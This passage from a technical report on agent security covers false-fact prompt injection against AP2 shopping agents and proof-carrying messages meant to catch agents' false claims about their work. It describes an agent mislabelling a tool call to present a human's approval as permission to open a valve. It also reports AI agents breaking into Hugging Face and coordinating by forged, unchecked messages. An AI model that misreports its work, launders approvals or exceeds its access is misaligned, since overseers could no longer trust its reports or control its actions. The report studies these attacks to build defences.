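In the tests, the token and the cart comparison each blocked the attack they targeted without rejecting any legitimate purchases. But the cart comparison accepted all 68 carts that came from a successful false-fact attack, because the carts matched the listing. The confirmation rule flagged all 68, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases in which the more expensive product was the right choice, including every one where the user had given no budget. A merchant could avoid the rule by promoting the cheapest product, and the rule only helps if users read the question before approving.

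AP2's security document assumes that any agent may be an attacker, and relies on limits in the mandates, such as a list of permitted payees and a maximum price. The sample agent for purchases that a user confirms in person leaves these limits empty. When Louck and colleagues applied the limits to recorded attacks, the limits stopped all 634 redirected payments and all 534 inflated prices. They missed all 597 extra items because the cart totals did not change.

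The model can also provide some protection. The false-fact attack succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models and 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 tended to check the claim with the merchant, decline to recommend the expensive product or suggest a third one. Louck and colleagues argue that AP2 can't depend on this resistance, because each company chooses its own model and neither price nor general ability predicted which models would resist.

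Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it in, but followed it in all 12 trials when the assistant read the same sentence on a web page. Shopping agents normally read merchants' text on web pages.

### Messages that carry evidence

An agent can also make false statements about its own work. For example, valve-agent might tell the pump station's agent that Ana has approved a command. A signature proves that valve-agent made the statement, but a misled agent can sign a false one. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes proof-carrying messages, in which an agent attaches evidence it could not have written itself.

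The system works like this:

1. The agent's tool calls go through a separate service, the signer, which holds the keys and records each call in a log. The agent can't write to the log.
2. For important actions, another trusted program runs the tool and reports the result, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's word.
3. When the agent sends a message, the signer signs it. The message includes the relevant records, with proof that they are in the log.
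4. The receiver's code checks the evidence and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report can never be proven.

The log uses the same kind of hash tree as the transparency logs for firmware. Code can check only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a certain website, and that it wrote a certain file.

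Even these are easy to get wrong. Agents name their own tool calls, so an agent could name a harmless file-read request "valve-2-approved", get Ana to approve it, and present her approval as permission to open the valve. The receiver's code therefore needs the record of her answer, the question she was asked and the call that question referred to. The code can also check that the approved call matches the present request, so that approval for 10% can't be used for 30%. A command can also run tests and report success even if they fail, so the receiver accepts only plain test commands from a fixed list of programs.

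Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a false claim. The receiver accepted 10 of the false ones, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. Plain A2A, which has no such check, accepted all 712, and Ghosh's models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Ghosh designed the protocol, the benchmark and those models, and the existing protocols were mostly built for other purposes. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the existing protocols do not solve this problem.

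All 10 mistakes involved out-of-date evidence. The tests had passed, then failed after someone changed the code, and the sender cited the genuine record of the earlier success in a new message. A nonce or timestamp on the message can't detect this, because it shows only whether the message is new, not whether the facts in it are still true. A waterworks could make the same mistake if it acted on a signed water-level reading taken before the tank filled up.

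A signed manifest passes on what the user wants, while a proof-carrying message gives evidence of what an agent has done. A request can also carry a grant, which starts from a person's approval of exact terms. As with Rajagopalan and Rao's signed prompts, agents can only narrow the grant as they pass it on. The evidence in a proof-carrying message would not expose the merchant with the $65 seal, because it could prove that the agent had visited the merchant's website but not that the information there was true.

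The design also depends on the signer, which becomes part of the trusted computing base. An intruder who took it over could produce proof of anything. Ghosh recommends running the signer under a different user account, on a different machine or in a different trust domain from the agents.

### Signatures on an improvised message board

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through a shared message board that had no authentication. Each agent chose the name it put at the start of a message, so any agent could use another's name. Near the end of the incident, after one agent suspected that a message was fake, another posted a public key and began signing critical messages, such as orders to wait or go ahead. At least 19 agents eventually posted keys, but only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages carried signatures. By checking a signature, an agent could confirm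 that a message came from the holder of a key it had seen before, but not that the holder had any right to give orders, because no authority had vouched for the keys and the agents trusted each one the first time it appeared. At least one agent acted on a message marked "SIGNED" without checking the signature.
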